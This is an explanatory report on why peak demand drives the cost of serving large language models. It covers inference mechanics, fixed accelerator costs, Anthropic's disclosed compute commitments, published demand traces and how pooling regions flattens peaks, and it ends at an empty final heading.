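# Why peak demand drives the cost of serving large language models

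## What happens when a model answers a request?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developer first trains it, using a long computation to set its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Running the trained model for users is a separate activity, called inference or serving, that continues for as long as people send requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google serve their own models, and other companies serve models whose weights anyone can download.

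Providers bill most of this work by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, the ratio that *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses. Providers themselves pay mainly for accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run the model, and they pay by the hour. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator held for one hour, whether the chip is busy or idle. How well a provider's income matches its costs therefore depends on when requests come in and how the machines process them.

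### From prompt to answer

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models. In late 2025, the average prompt there was more than 6,000 tokens (about 4,500 words) and the average answer was about 400 tokens (about 300 words), according to *State of AI* (2026), a study of its traffic. Prompts are long because users attach documents, code and the earlier part of the conversation.

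The service first has to route the request to a machine. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's system, in which one router picks a data-centre region, by distance or by how busy each region is, and a second router in that region sends the request to a group of chips that already has the right model loaded.

Those chips then process the prompt, a phase called prefill. The model processes all 6,000 tokens in parallel, which requires so much arithmetic that the chips' arithmetic speed usually determines how long prefill takes. For each token, every attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to draw information from them. The machine stores both lists in the key-value cache so that the model doesn't have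 to process the whole text again for every token it adds.

In the decode phase, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. At every step the chip reads the model's weights and the cached keys and values of all earlier tokens, then adds an entry to the cache for the new token. By the end of this request the cache covers 6,400 tokens, including both prompt and answer, as the survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes. Each step requires little arithmetic but a lot of reading, so memory speed determines how fast the model writes. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that prefill and decode often run on different servers for this reason.

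Providers can keep the cache after a request ends. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used coding agents, programs that call a model repeatedly while they edit and test software. The median call reused about 119,000 tokens of cached history, added 875 new ones and produced 214. About 96% of all input tokens came from the cache. But cached text takes up memory that other users could use, and providers clear it after a while. When a developer paused too long to read or think, the machine had to prefill the history again. Such misses caused 3.8 times as much prefill as the new input did. The sample is small and comes from the researchers' own use, but it shows that a modern request can differ greatly from a short question and a short reply.

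### Why the model must already be loaded

Decode reads the weights at every step, and only the memory attached directly to the accelerator can supply them fast enough. For example, a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes. By Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, a flash storage card delivers about 4 gigabytes a second, so a single pass over the weights would take 35 seconds, and the model would generate fewer than two tokens a minute. One stack of current high-bandwidth memory delivers about 1,600 gigabytes a second, and a new accelerator carries eight stacks, so the same pass takes about a hundredth of a second.

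A large model does not fit in the memory of one accelerator chip, so the provider spreads it over several. A replica is one loaded copy of a model. It may need one accelerator for a small model and eight or more for a large one. The replica needs all of its accelerators to produce even one token, and the provider cannot use them for a different model while the replica stays loaded.

Starting another replica is slow for someone waiting for an answer. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports startup times of around 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion weights, 160 seconds for models of about 70 billion and 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. When the model was already loaded, the first token of a reply to a 1,000-token prompt took 0.08 to 0.81 seconds to arrive.

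Moving the weights is only part of that delay. The serving software must also load its own libraries, start a process for each chip, set aside memory for the key-value cache and prepare the code the chips will run. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) analyzes these steps in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and finds that weight-loading time grows in proportion to model size, while some other steps hardly depend on it. Researchers disagree about how much of the start-up time each step takes. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, building the model and loading its weights took more than half of the time, while *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) reports only 5 to 11% for weight loading. Different storage and software could explain much of the difference. If the lower figure is typical, faster disks alone will not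 shorten start-up much.

These timings assume that chips are free and the model's files are nearby. Jaiswal and colleagues report that deploying a model in Microsoft's data centres takes about ten minutes when its files are in the same region and about two hours when they come from another. Engineers are shortening the wait, and InstantInfer starts models up to 7.2 times faster than existing software. But a new replica still cannot answer a waiting request as quickly as one that is already loaded.

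### Why requests share a machine

A chip that reads 140 gigabytes of weights to produce one token for one user does very little computation for the amount of data it reads. Serving software therefore groups many requests into a batch, which a replica processes together in one step. In each step, the replica reads the weights once and produces one token for every request in the batch, rather than reading them again for each request.

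Early systems processed requests in fixed batches, so short requests had to wait for the longest answer in the batch to finish. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) describes continuous batching, in which requests join and leave the batch at any step. A replica can then stay full as long as enough requests are arriving.

Larger batches make text appear more slowly for every user, because the chip must read a separate key-value cache for each request at every step. Memory also sets a hard limit on batch size, since the caches have to fit beside the weights. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Quanyan Zhu, 2026) treats the choice of batch size as a trade-off between a replica's total output and the speed each user gets. A replica's capacity in tokens per hour therefore depends on how fast each user's answer has to come.

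The same mechanism raises the provider's cost per request when traffic is low. A replica with three requests in its batch still reads all the weights at every step and uses as many accelerators as one with a full batch.

### Work that cannot wait and work that can

Interactive requests, such as a chat, a code suggestion or a translation during a call, come from a user who is waiting and expects an answer at a promised speed. Deferrable work can wait minutes, hours or a day. Jaiswal and colleagues give the example of nightly summaries of a company's documents, due within 24 hours. In the Microsoft traffic they studied, interactive requests rose and fell with the time of day, while non-interactive requests came at a lower and steadier rate all week. Both kinds of work may involve identical computation, with the same model reading the same document, but providers charge less for the longer deadline.

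Users notice how long they wait for the first token and for the complete answer. A latency promise is the response time or output speed that a provider commits to for interactive work. Jaiswal and colleagues describe limits on the time to the first token that range from a second to a minute, depending on the product, and that a set share of requests (95%, say) must meet. Some providers publish their promises. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, the price page for a faster, more expensive service, listed "99% > 80 tokens per second" for the model GPT-5.6 Sol and 50 tokens per second for the older GPT-5.5. Microsoft's *Priority processing* sets a target of 100 tokens per second for GPT-5.5. Because the two companies list different speeds for the same model, the speed on offer is evidently the provider's decision rather than a fixed property of the model.

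These commitments still leave a provider some room to slow its answers in a busy hour, which affects how many machines it needs. OpenAI judges speed by the median request in each five-minute period, and only Enterprise customers get the guarantee, according to the footnotes in OpenAI's *Prioritetsbearbetning för API-kunder*, a Swedish edition of the page. For its GPT-6 models, OpenAI lists a commitment to 99.9% uptime but none on speed. Microsoft may move priority requests to its standard service when demand for the priority service peaks.

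### Peak, average and utilisation

Consider an illustrative provider with one model and a regular day. To keep things simple, the figures count output tokens only.

| Part of the day (illustrative) | Hours | Tokens per hour | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 8 | 40 million | 320 million |
| Ordinary hours | 12 | 70 million | 840 million |
| Busiest hours | 4 | 100 million | 400 million |
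| Whole day | 24 | 65 million on average | 1,560 million |

Peak demand is the highest rate in the period, here 100 million tokens an hour. Average demand is the day's total divided by 24, or 65 million. The load factor is average demand divided by peak demand, which gives 65%. The term comes from electricity supply. Electropedia's *load factor* (1973), part of that field's international vocabulary, warns against using the term without naming the demand and the period. This matters for tokens too, because if this provider measured demand by the minute instead of by the hour, its peak would probably be well above the 100-million rate, and its load factor would be lower for the same usage.

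Load factor describes only demand, whereas utilisation measures a fleet's output as a share of the most it could produce while meeting its latency promise. If the provider keeps a 10% margin over its peak, its replicas can produce 110 million tokens an hour at the promised speed. Its utilisation over the day is then 65 divided by 110, or 59%. Real figures can be close to this. From 30 days of hourly traffic on a public inference marketplace, Quanyan Zhu calculated that a fleet just large enough for the peak would average 69% utilisation, or 63% with a 10% margin.

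The clause about the latency promise is needed because attainable output depends on that promise. If the provider promised slower answers, it could run larger batches, and the same chips could produce more than 110 million tokens an hour. Utilisation would then fall on the same traffic because attainable output would be higher.

Monitoring tools use a similar name for a different measure. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), the manual for its chip-monitoring interface, defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time in the last sample period, a second or less, during which at least one program was running on the chip. The figure does not depend on how much of the chip the program used. A Facebook talk at NVIDIA's 2019 conference gave an extreme case in which one thread running without a break produces a reading of 100% while occupying perhaps 0.1% of the chip's resources. A replica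 writing a single answer at three in the morning can likewise appear almost fully busy, though it could produce many times as much with a full batch. *GPU utilization*, a glossary entry from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the same point about basic monitoring figures. A dashboard reading of 95% is therefore a poor guide to how much more traffic a fleet could carry.

Suppose the illustrative provider's customers send 80 million more tokens a day, an increase of about 5%. If the extra requests come at night, the nighttime rate rises from 40 to 50 million tokens an hour, which the existing replicas can easily handle. If they all come in the four busiest hours, the peak rises from 100 to 120 million tokens an hour, and the provider needs 20% more machines to keep the same margin of spare capacity.

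The example's result depends largely on assuming that a machine costs the same whether it is busy or idle, and that the provider can neither return machines at night nor find other work for them. Each of these assumptions may not fully hold for real providers. The claim to be tested is that the total cost of serving a model follows the busiest hours more closely than the total number of tokens, and whether it is true depends on how far the assumptions hold.

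## How much of the bill is fixed, and how much follows use?

An accelerator costs its owner almost as much in a quiet hour as in a busy one. Most of the cost is for equipment and buildings that the owner bought or leased long before requests arrived. A small part, mainly extra electricity, depends on how much text the model processes.

### What an accelerator-hour pays for

Before chips can serve any requests, someone has to buy them, along with servers and networking equipment. Someone also has to put up a building with cooling, connect it to the power grid and pay people to run it. GPUs and other equipment are by far the largest item, at around 80% of a data centre's cost according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

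Equipment makes up an even larger share of the hourly cost, because chips go out of date faster than buildings do. Suppose that, for each accelerator in a data centre, the owner spends $40,000 on equipment that lasts five years and $10,000 on a building and power connection that last 20 years. Spread evenly over every hour of those lives, the equipment costs 91 cents an hour and the building and connection about 6 cents. If the equipment lasted three years, it would cost $1.52 an hour, and if it lasted seven, 65 cents. The owner must also cover interest, staff and electricity.

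Many providers rent instead, paying one hourly price that covers all these items, and rents vary widely. *The Implied Rate Is Twice What AWS Charges* (Harmon, 2026) takes the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay for the Colossus computing clusters, a figure SpaceX disclosed in May 2026, and divides it among 220,000 GPUs. The result is $7.78 per GPU-hour, roughly double what Amazon's cloud charges without a long contract for an NVIDIA H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022. The comparison is loose because it assumes that Anthropic has the use of every chip for the whole month, and because the clusters may contain newer chips than the H100.

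| Part of the cost | What determines its size | Effect of one more request |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Number of accelerators | None |
| Networking | Number of accelerators and how they are linked | None |
| Building and cooling plant | Floor space and the most heat the machines can give off | None |
| Power connection | The most power the site can draw | None |
| Staff | Size of the fleet and the company | None |
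| Electricity for loaded but idle machines | Number of replicas kept loaded | None |
| Extra electricity for computing | Work the machines do | A small increase |

The table assumes the fleet has spare capacity for the request. A provider that rents its machines at a flat rate may not even see the increase in the last row, because the machines' owner pays the electricity bill.

### How much electricity does a request add?

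In Zhu's model of an inference fleet, an accelerator draws the least power when it is parked, with no model loaded. With a model loaded, it draws more power even when idle. Only the power above this idle level depends on requests, and it rises in proportion to the share of the accelerator's capacity in use.

Zhu's illustrative figures are $2.50 for an accelerator-hour, 0.45 kilowatts for the extra power that decoding at full load draws compared with idling, and $0.065 for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. An hour at full load therefore adds

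0.45 kW × 1 hour × $0.065 per kWh = $0.029,

or about 3 cents. That is roughly 1% of the cost of the accelerator-hour. At half load, the extra electricity costs about 1.5 cents.

This calculation leaves out the power used for cooling and electrical conversion, which also rises when the chips work harder. It covers only decoding, whereas prefill requires more arithmetic and can push a chip closer to its power limit. Electricity also costs much more than $0.065 in some places.

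NVIDIA's power ratings help test how much these omissions could matter. The H100 is rated at up to 700 watts, so an increase of 450 watts over idle is plausible. NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 server can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including the processors, memory and fans. Suppose that the server drew all of this power when in use and none when idle, and that cooling added another 30%. At Zhu's electricity price, an hour at full power would then cost about 11 cents per chip in energy, or 4% of $2.50. Doubling the electricity price would raise that to 9%. Even with these assumptions, which deliberately overstate the share of power that follows use, more than 90% of the cost stays the same when the machine is idle.

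Electricity is also a small share of market prices for whole sites. MBI Deep Dives, an investment newsletter, quotes a cloud company that was negotiating short rentals, typically of up to six months, at $40 million to $50 million per megawatt. One megawatt running nonstop for a year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which cost about $570,000 at $0.065 per kilowatt-hour. Electricity is therefore at most about 1.4% of the quoted price if that price covers a year, or about 0.7% if it covers six months. The share would be larger under a long contract, which is cheaper than a short rental.

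Requests add very little to the cost of a whole fleet. An illustrative fleet of 1,000 accelerators at $2.50 an hour each costs $60,000 a day before anyone sends a request. At 59% utilisation, as for the illustrative provider above, requests add about $414 a day in electricity. If customers sent half as many requests the next day, the provider would save $207, or about 0.3% of its daily cost.

Part of the electricity bill depends on capacity too. A provider that expects a busy afternoon keeps more replicas loaded in the morning, and each draws idle power whether or not requests arrive. The provider can save some of that power by unloading replicas and putting their chips in a low-power state, but it then has to wait for a model to load when demand returns.

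A data centre's energy use rises and falls with demand, but its electrical equipment, like its stock of chips, has to be sized for the maximum. If 1,000 accelerators and their cooling can together draw 1.7 megawatts, the transformers, cables and cooling plant must handle 1.7 megawatts, even if the site averages 1 megawatt. Large electricity users also commonly pay a charge based on their highest draw, on top of the price per kilowatt-hour. In Zhu's model, a limit on the site's total power can stop a provider from using accelerators it already has.

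### How long does the rest stay fixed?

Whether a cost is fixed depends on the time period considered. Within an hour, if a fleet has spare capacity, the marginal cost of a request (what one more request adds to total cost) is little more than the cost of its electricity. Zhu's model plans in 15-minute periods and excludes the cost of the accelerators from each period's profit. That cost is sunk, meaning that the provider owes it whatever it decides, because it owns or leases the accelerators for much longer than 15 minutes.

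Over weeks or months, a provider can let short rentals lapse, cancel some contracts and postpone new ones. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, are partly flexible. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on them over terms that run into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the machines arrive. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The cost is therefore flexible over the years to 2029 but fixed in any given week, and the 90-day notice period alone comes to more than $9 billion at the full rate.

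A longer contract fixes the cost for years. Owning chips fixes it for their useful life, after which the owner can decide not to replace them. That life is hard to predict. According to Contrary Research, rents for the four-year-old H100 began to rise in 2026, although much better chips were available. An owner who had planned to write the chips off after four years would have found them still earning money, so each hour of use would have cost less than planned. An owner with too many machines could also have rented some out, so owning chips is less risky when demand for them is strong. If demand collapsed, many owners would be trying to rent out chips at once.

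Buildings and grid connections take the longest to change. Contrary Research notes that the largest data-centre campuses, of 100 megawatts or more, need utility-scale power and permits that take several years.

Over a long enough period, every cost varies. A provider whose traffic doubles and stays there will eventually buy more machines, and their cost is part of the long-run marginal cost of the extra traffic. But the provider buys them to match a forecast, and once it has them, its bill is the same whether or not the forecast was right. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. If it arranges too little, customers go to competitors, and if it arranges too much, revenue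 may not cover the bill. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's share offering provides unusually detailed evidence of how this works in practice. The company filed its prospectus (Form S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times in November.

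The October filing left the total of Anthropic's compute commitments blank, so each writer had to decide which contracts to add up, and early reports differed by hundreds of billions of dollars. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported the total given in that title. Tully counted $630 billion across seven contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion.

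The amendment of 2 November supplied the missing figure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that purchase commitments and leases Anthropic had signed by 30 September or since came to about $895.4 billion, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure." The amendment of 10 November raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes. This total covers both purchases and leases, includes contracts signed after the quarter ended, and extends to 2045. Anthropic expects to incur about half of it, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030. The $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

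This total excludes Anthropic's agreement to take capacity on Google's own AI chips between 2028 and 2031, for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. Zinner notes that the company keeps this amount out of its table of commitments because it depends on delivery, pricing and other conditions.

Anthropic owes only part of the $900.9 billion regardless of use. The firmest part is its minimum payments to three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. These payments total $276.2 billion, or about 31% of the bill. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it, although it may also cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft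 fails to deliver.

Tully uses a broader measure and classes 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, as non-cancellable. That is about half of the later total, though the later total includes contracts that Tully did not count. Anthropic probably must pay at least 30% of its commitments, and perhaps about half, whether or not it uses the machines.

These minimums apply to total spending over seven to ten years, so we can infer little from them about how Anthropic pays for a particular night. A company could meet such a minimum while using more machines in some months than in others, and any spending above the minimum could follow use more closely. The contracts are strong evidence that the bill would not shrink much if demand fell for a year, but weaker evidence about the difference between three in the morning and three in the afternoon. The physical costs of an accelerator-hour are a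 better guide to that difference.

A provider can have less of its cost fixed by signing shorter contracts, but these were expensive in 2026. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of that year, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The company's explanation, quoted by Rijo, gives two main causes, which are $2.0 billion in charges for a donation programme and $5.0 billion for compute on short-term commitments. It says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, but not how much more. If the whole $5.0 billion falls within Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense, short-term capacity made up about half of that expense in the quarter.

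Anthropic has mostly rented its computing capacity until now, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital goods in the first half of 2026. Tully reports that it now plans in some cases to buy the chips itself and install them in data centres that other companies operate. Owning the chips would tie more of its costs to the life of the hardware.

### Why the expense does not move with sales

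Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense grew much more slowly than its revenue at first, then faster. The half-year figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the quarterly ones from Tully, Rijo and Sean. The first-quarter figures are the half-year figures minus the second-quarter ones.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Expense per dollar of revenue |
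|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.01 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.71 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

The last column fell by three quarters in a year and then rose again. It would have stayed roughly level if compute costs had been proportional to sales, as a baker's flour costs are. According to Zinner's summary, the prospectus attributes the fall to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity the company had committed to in advance. The third-quarter rise came as Anthropic added expensive short-term machines. Changes in prices, the mix of models and software efficiency could also move the ratio, so the table is consistent with a committed cost but doesn't prove it.

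Much of this expense doesn't come from answering customers, because Anthropic uses the same kinds of machines to train new models and run experiments. Its cost of revenue, the accounting line for serving customers, was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, while compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion. Even if all of the cost of revenue were compute, it would be only 27% of that expense. The cost of some other serving, such as answers to free users, may appear elsewhere in the accounts. The same $2.4 billion, set against revenue of $16.3 billion, gives the 85% margin in Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

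Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the computing and infrastructure cost of research and development. That cannot be right, because it exceeds the total computing and infrastructure expense of $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion is more likely the full research budget, including salaries and other costs.

The $900.9 billion shows how heavily a leading developer commits itself in advance, but Anthropic did not necessarily size those commitments for its customers' busiest hours. Research plans may explain much of the total. If Anthropic moves 1,000 rented accelerators from training to serving for an afternoon, the rent stays the same, though the cost may appear on a different line of the accounts.

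### Does billing by the token make the cost variable?

A company that builds a product on someone else's model has good reason to treat inference as a variable cost, because it pays for the tokens it uses. If its users leave, the bill falls to zero. On this view, concerns about fixed costs and peak demand are outdated, because anyone can buy model output by the token.

The view is correct for the buyer. The provider still has to keep the machines available, and billing by the token leaves it with the risk that they will go unused. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from enterprise customers who pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's agreements with its largest cloud suppliers require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage", according to the filing Zinner quotes.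 A customer who sends a million fewer tokens saves the full price of those tokens, while Anthropic saves at most a little electricity, and perhaps not even that if the cloud company pays the power bill.

Some companies that sell tokens do have variable costs. A marketplace that passes requests on to other providers and pays them by the token has costs that track its sales almost exactly, because someone else pays for the machines, including the hours they sit idle. However many resellers are involved, the company that finally supplies the computing has either bought its hardware or leased it by the year.

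Providers can pass some of the risk to their customers. Anthropic has been moving enterprise customers to multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, with a fixed minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens. Kahn reports that by June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come. That is about two-thirds of the $16.3 billion it took in over the preceding six months, but it would cover less than a sixth of the $70.7 billion in commitments that fall due in the year after September.

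## How uneven is demand, and how far does pooling flatten it?

A provider pays for its machines at all hours, so the more demand differs between its busiest and quietest hours, the more unused capacity it pays for. Published records show that one marketplace gets 2.6 times as much demand in the busiest hour of the day as in the quietest. In a Microsoft record of coding requests, the ratio reached 15.6 on one day. Providers can narrow this gap by pooling, which means serving customers with different busy hours from one fleet.

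### Bursts within minutes

Most of what outsiders know about demand comes from traces, logs that record when each request arrived and usually how many tokens it contained. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud over four months. Even within 20 minutes, requests to the general-purpose models often came in bursts. The paper measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the average gap. It is 1 when customers act independently at a steady overall rate, and higher when requests bunch together.

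The bunching seems to come more from software than from people. A role-playing model, which people mostly use through chatbots, had no bursts on the day examined, while the general-purpose models probably also received requests from programs that submit many at once. Traffic to the largest model also changed during the week, from bursty on Monday and Tuesday to steady on Thursday and Friday.

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models between April 2025 and April 2026 on Chutes, a platform that runs both well-known open models and customers' own. Demand for most of the models came in bursts, and busy and quiet periods both tended to last. This makes the bursts easier to manage, because a provider has time to load another replica during a long burst but not during one that lasts a few seconds.

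*BurstGPT* (2024) uses an older trace, from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, to show that real traffic can degrade the performance of serving systems. Researchers still use the BurstGPT trace to simulate demand, although it is small by current standards. It has 5.29 million requests over four months, or about 44,000 a day, compared with about 17 million a day on Chutes.

### The daily cycle

Over a day, demand follows people's waking and working hours. Chutes was busiest, particularly on weekdays, in the afternoon and evening UTC, which covers the European afternoon and most of the American working day. Demand for Alibaba's models peaked in the afternoon and dropped in the early morning, and the swing was especially large for a code-completion model.

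*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes a similar day at a Chinese service that routes requests to many providers. Requests were fewest between 6 and 8 am, peaked between 3 and 4 pm and stayed fairly high in the evening. The number of active users rose again between 9 and 11 pm without a matching rise in requests, so late-evening users each sent fewer requests than daytime users.

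Demand in Microsoft Azure's May 2024 trace of coding requests varies greatly over the day. *Scalable Joint Resource Allocation for SLO-Constrained LLM Inference in Heterogeneous GPU Clouds* (Cheng and Nguyen, 2026) counts the requests in five-minute windows. On 14 May the rate rose from about 28,000 requests an hour in the early morning to about 300,000 in the evening, roughly 10 times as many. On 15 May the peak was 15.6 times the low. The trace has 3.21 million requests for 14 May, or about 134,000 an hour on average, so the load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) was about 45% that day.

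The newest profile is much flatter. Zhu used 30 days of hourly token volumes from Qubax, a public marketplace for inference, and found that the busiest hour had 2.6 times the volume of the quietest. With this profile, a fleet just large enough for the peak has the 69% utilisation mentioned earlier, or 63% with 10% spare capacity above the peak.

| Trace | Dates | Sample and unit | Daily pattern |
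|---|---|---|---|
| Azure coding | 10–16 May 2024 | 16.8 million requests, counted every five minutes | Peak about 10 times the trough on 14 May, 15.6 times on 15 May |
| Microsoft, several products | One week in November 2024 | Over 8 million requests to four models in three US regions | Interactive requests follow the day, others stay steady |
| Alibaba | Four months, published in 2025 | 3.54 billion requests to 12 models | Afternoon peak, early-morning low |
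| Chutes | April 2025 to April 2026 | 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models | Peak in the afternoon and evening, UTC |
| Chinese router | Published in May 2026 | Requests, relative to the level at noon | Peak at 3–4 pm, low at 6–8 am |
| Qubax | 30 days, retrieved 1 November 2026 | Tokens per hour, averaged over the month | Peak 2.6 times the trough |

The 2024 and 2026 figures measure different things, so they don't show that demand became several times flatter. Zhu's profile averages each hour of the day over a month, which hides peaks that fall at different hours on different days. If demand reaches 100 at 2 pm and 70 at 6 pm on one day, and the reverse on the next, the averaged profile shows 85 at both hours, although the provider needed capacity for 100 on both days. A fleet large enough to serve every day's peak that month would probably have averaged less than 69% utilization. Cheng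 and Nguyen's ratios are for single days and short windows, so they include brief spikes. The Azure trace also covers only coding, which people mostly do at work, while a marketplace combines many uses.

Counting requests can mislead too, because requests differ in size. For one of Alibaba's models, Xiang and colleagues found that the average input was 13% longer in the afternoon than at midnight and the average output 18% shorter. If the model received twice as many requests in the afternoon as at midnight, it would read 2.26 times as many tokens but write only 1.64 times as many. On Chutes, the number of replicas serving one popular model fell over two months while its request rate stayed about level, because the total number of tokens fell. Tokens are therefore a better measure of how many machines a provider needs, but most traces with daily patterns report requests.

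A site's power use varies much less than its customers' demand, because servers with a model loaded draw power even when idle. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models a site of 240 servers handling requests from an Azure trace, and finds that average power is 84% of peak. That figure is not a load factor for tokens.

### Weekends, launches and longer swings

Weekends lower the average further. Chutes had less traffic on weekends than on weekdays, and *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) cites earlier research that found the same for chatbots. Neither source gives the size of the drop. In his simulation, Zhu assumes that weekend demand is 91% of weekday demand. At that level, the illustrative provider with a daily load factor of 65% would have a weekly load factor of about 63%, only slightly lower. If weekend demand were 60% of weekday demand, as it might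 be for a product that people use only at work, the weekly load factor would be about 58%.

Published measurements of the surge after a launch are scarce. Zhu's simulation assumes that a launch doubles demand for one model within an hour, and that the surge lasts five hours and then fades over three. The Chutes trace does show demand for particular models changing over months. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1 dominated the early months, then lost share as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained it. Total daily requests rose until late summer and autumn 2025, then declined into early 2026. A provider that had bought enough machines for that autumn would have had too many by spring, even if demand had been steady within each day.

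### Why separate peaks partly cancel

Suppose a provider serves several regions, and D₁(t), D₂(t) and so on are their demands at hour t. If each region has its own fleet, the provider needs enough capacity for the sum of the peaks:

max D₁(t) + max D₂(t) + …

If all regions share one fleet, it needs enough for the peak of the sum:

max [D₁(t) + D₂(t) + …]

A fleet shared across regions never needs more capacity than separate regional fleets combined, and it needs less unless all regions peak in the same hour.

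Suppose the illustrative provider from earlier gains a second region with the same daily pattern, 12 hours apart.

| Hours on the first region's clock (illustrative) | First region | Second region | Combined, millions of tokens an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| 2–6 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| 6–8 | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| 8–12 | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| 12–14 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| 14–18 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
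| 18–20 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| 20–24 | 70 | 70 | 140 |

Separate fleets would need capacity for 200 million tokens an hour, while a shared fleet would need 140 million, or 30% less. Sharing raises the load factor from 65% to 93%. But the gain depends on the time difference. If the regions were three hours apart, like New York and California, their four busiest hours would overlap for one hour, so the shared fleet would still need capacity for 200 million.

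### Pooling across regions

*SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, also known as SkyWalker, that lets regions share their machines. It estimates how much pooling flattens demand using part of WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. Demand within single regions varied over the day by factors of 2.88 to 32.64, while demand for five regions combined varied by a factor of 1.29.

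They found that, with machines reserved on long contracts, a fleet sized for the combined global peak cost 40.5% less than separate fleets sized for each region's peak. Renting machines on demand, by the hour, and returning them when traffic fell cost 2.2 times as much as the shared reserved fleet, even though the researchers assumed an exact forecast, no start-up delay and a machine always available.

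The high price of on-demand machines explains this result. Xia and colleagues quote Amazon's prices for a server with eight H100s as $37.56 an hour on a three-year reservation and $98.32 on demand. At those prices, a reserved machine is cheaper if the provider needs it more than 38% of the time (37.56 divided by 98.32). If the 2.2-fold figure uses the same prices, the shared fleet's load factor must have been about 84% and the separate fleets' about 50%. On-demand machines would then have cost about 31% more than even the separate fleets. A provider with only one region would therefore also spend less by reserving enough machines for its peak than by renting them on demand, unless its demand were very uneven.

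SkyLB has a load balancer, a program that assigns requests to replicas, in each region. The load balancer sends a request to a local replica if one has room and otherwise passes it to another region's load balancer, which chooses a replica there. It is hard to tell whether a replica has room from its number of requests alone, because one request may finish within seconds while another takes tens of seconds and fills several gigabytes of memory. SkyLB therefore checks whether a replica has requests waiting before sending it more. In tests, SkyLB cut the total cost of serving by 25% compared with separate regional fleets. The 40.5% comes from demand curves alone, so the 25% is the better guide to what a working system can save.

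WildChat may also overstate the benefit of pooling. It contains chatbot conversations rather than the coding and office work that many paying customers do, and its regions happen to have busy hours that offset each other well. Chutes and Qubax sell over the internet, so their customers are presumably already international, yet both still have a clear daily cycle. A ratio of 1.29 is probably close to the best a provider can achieve.

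### Pooling across customers and models

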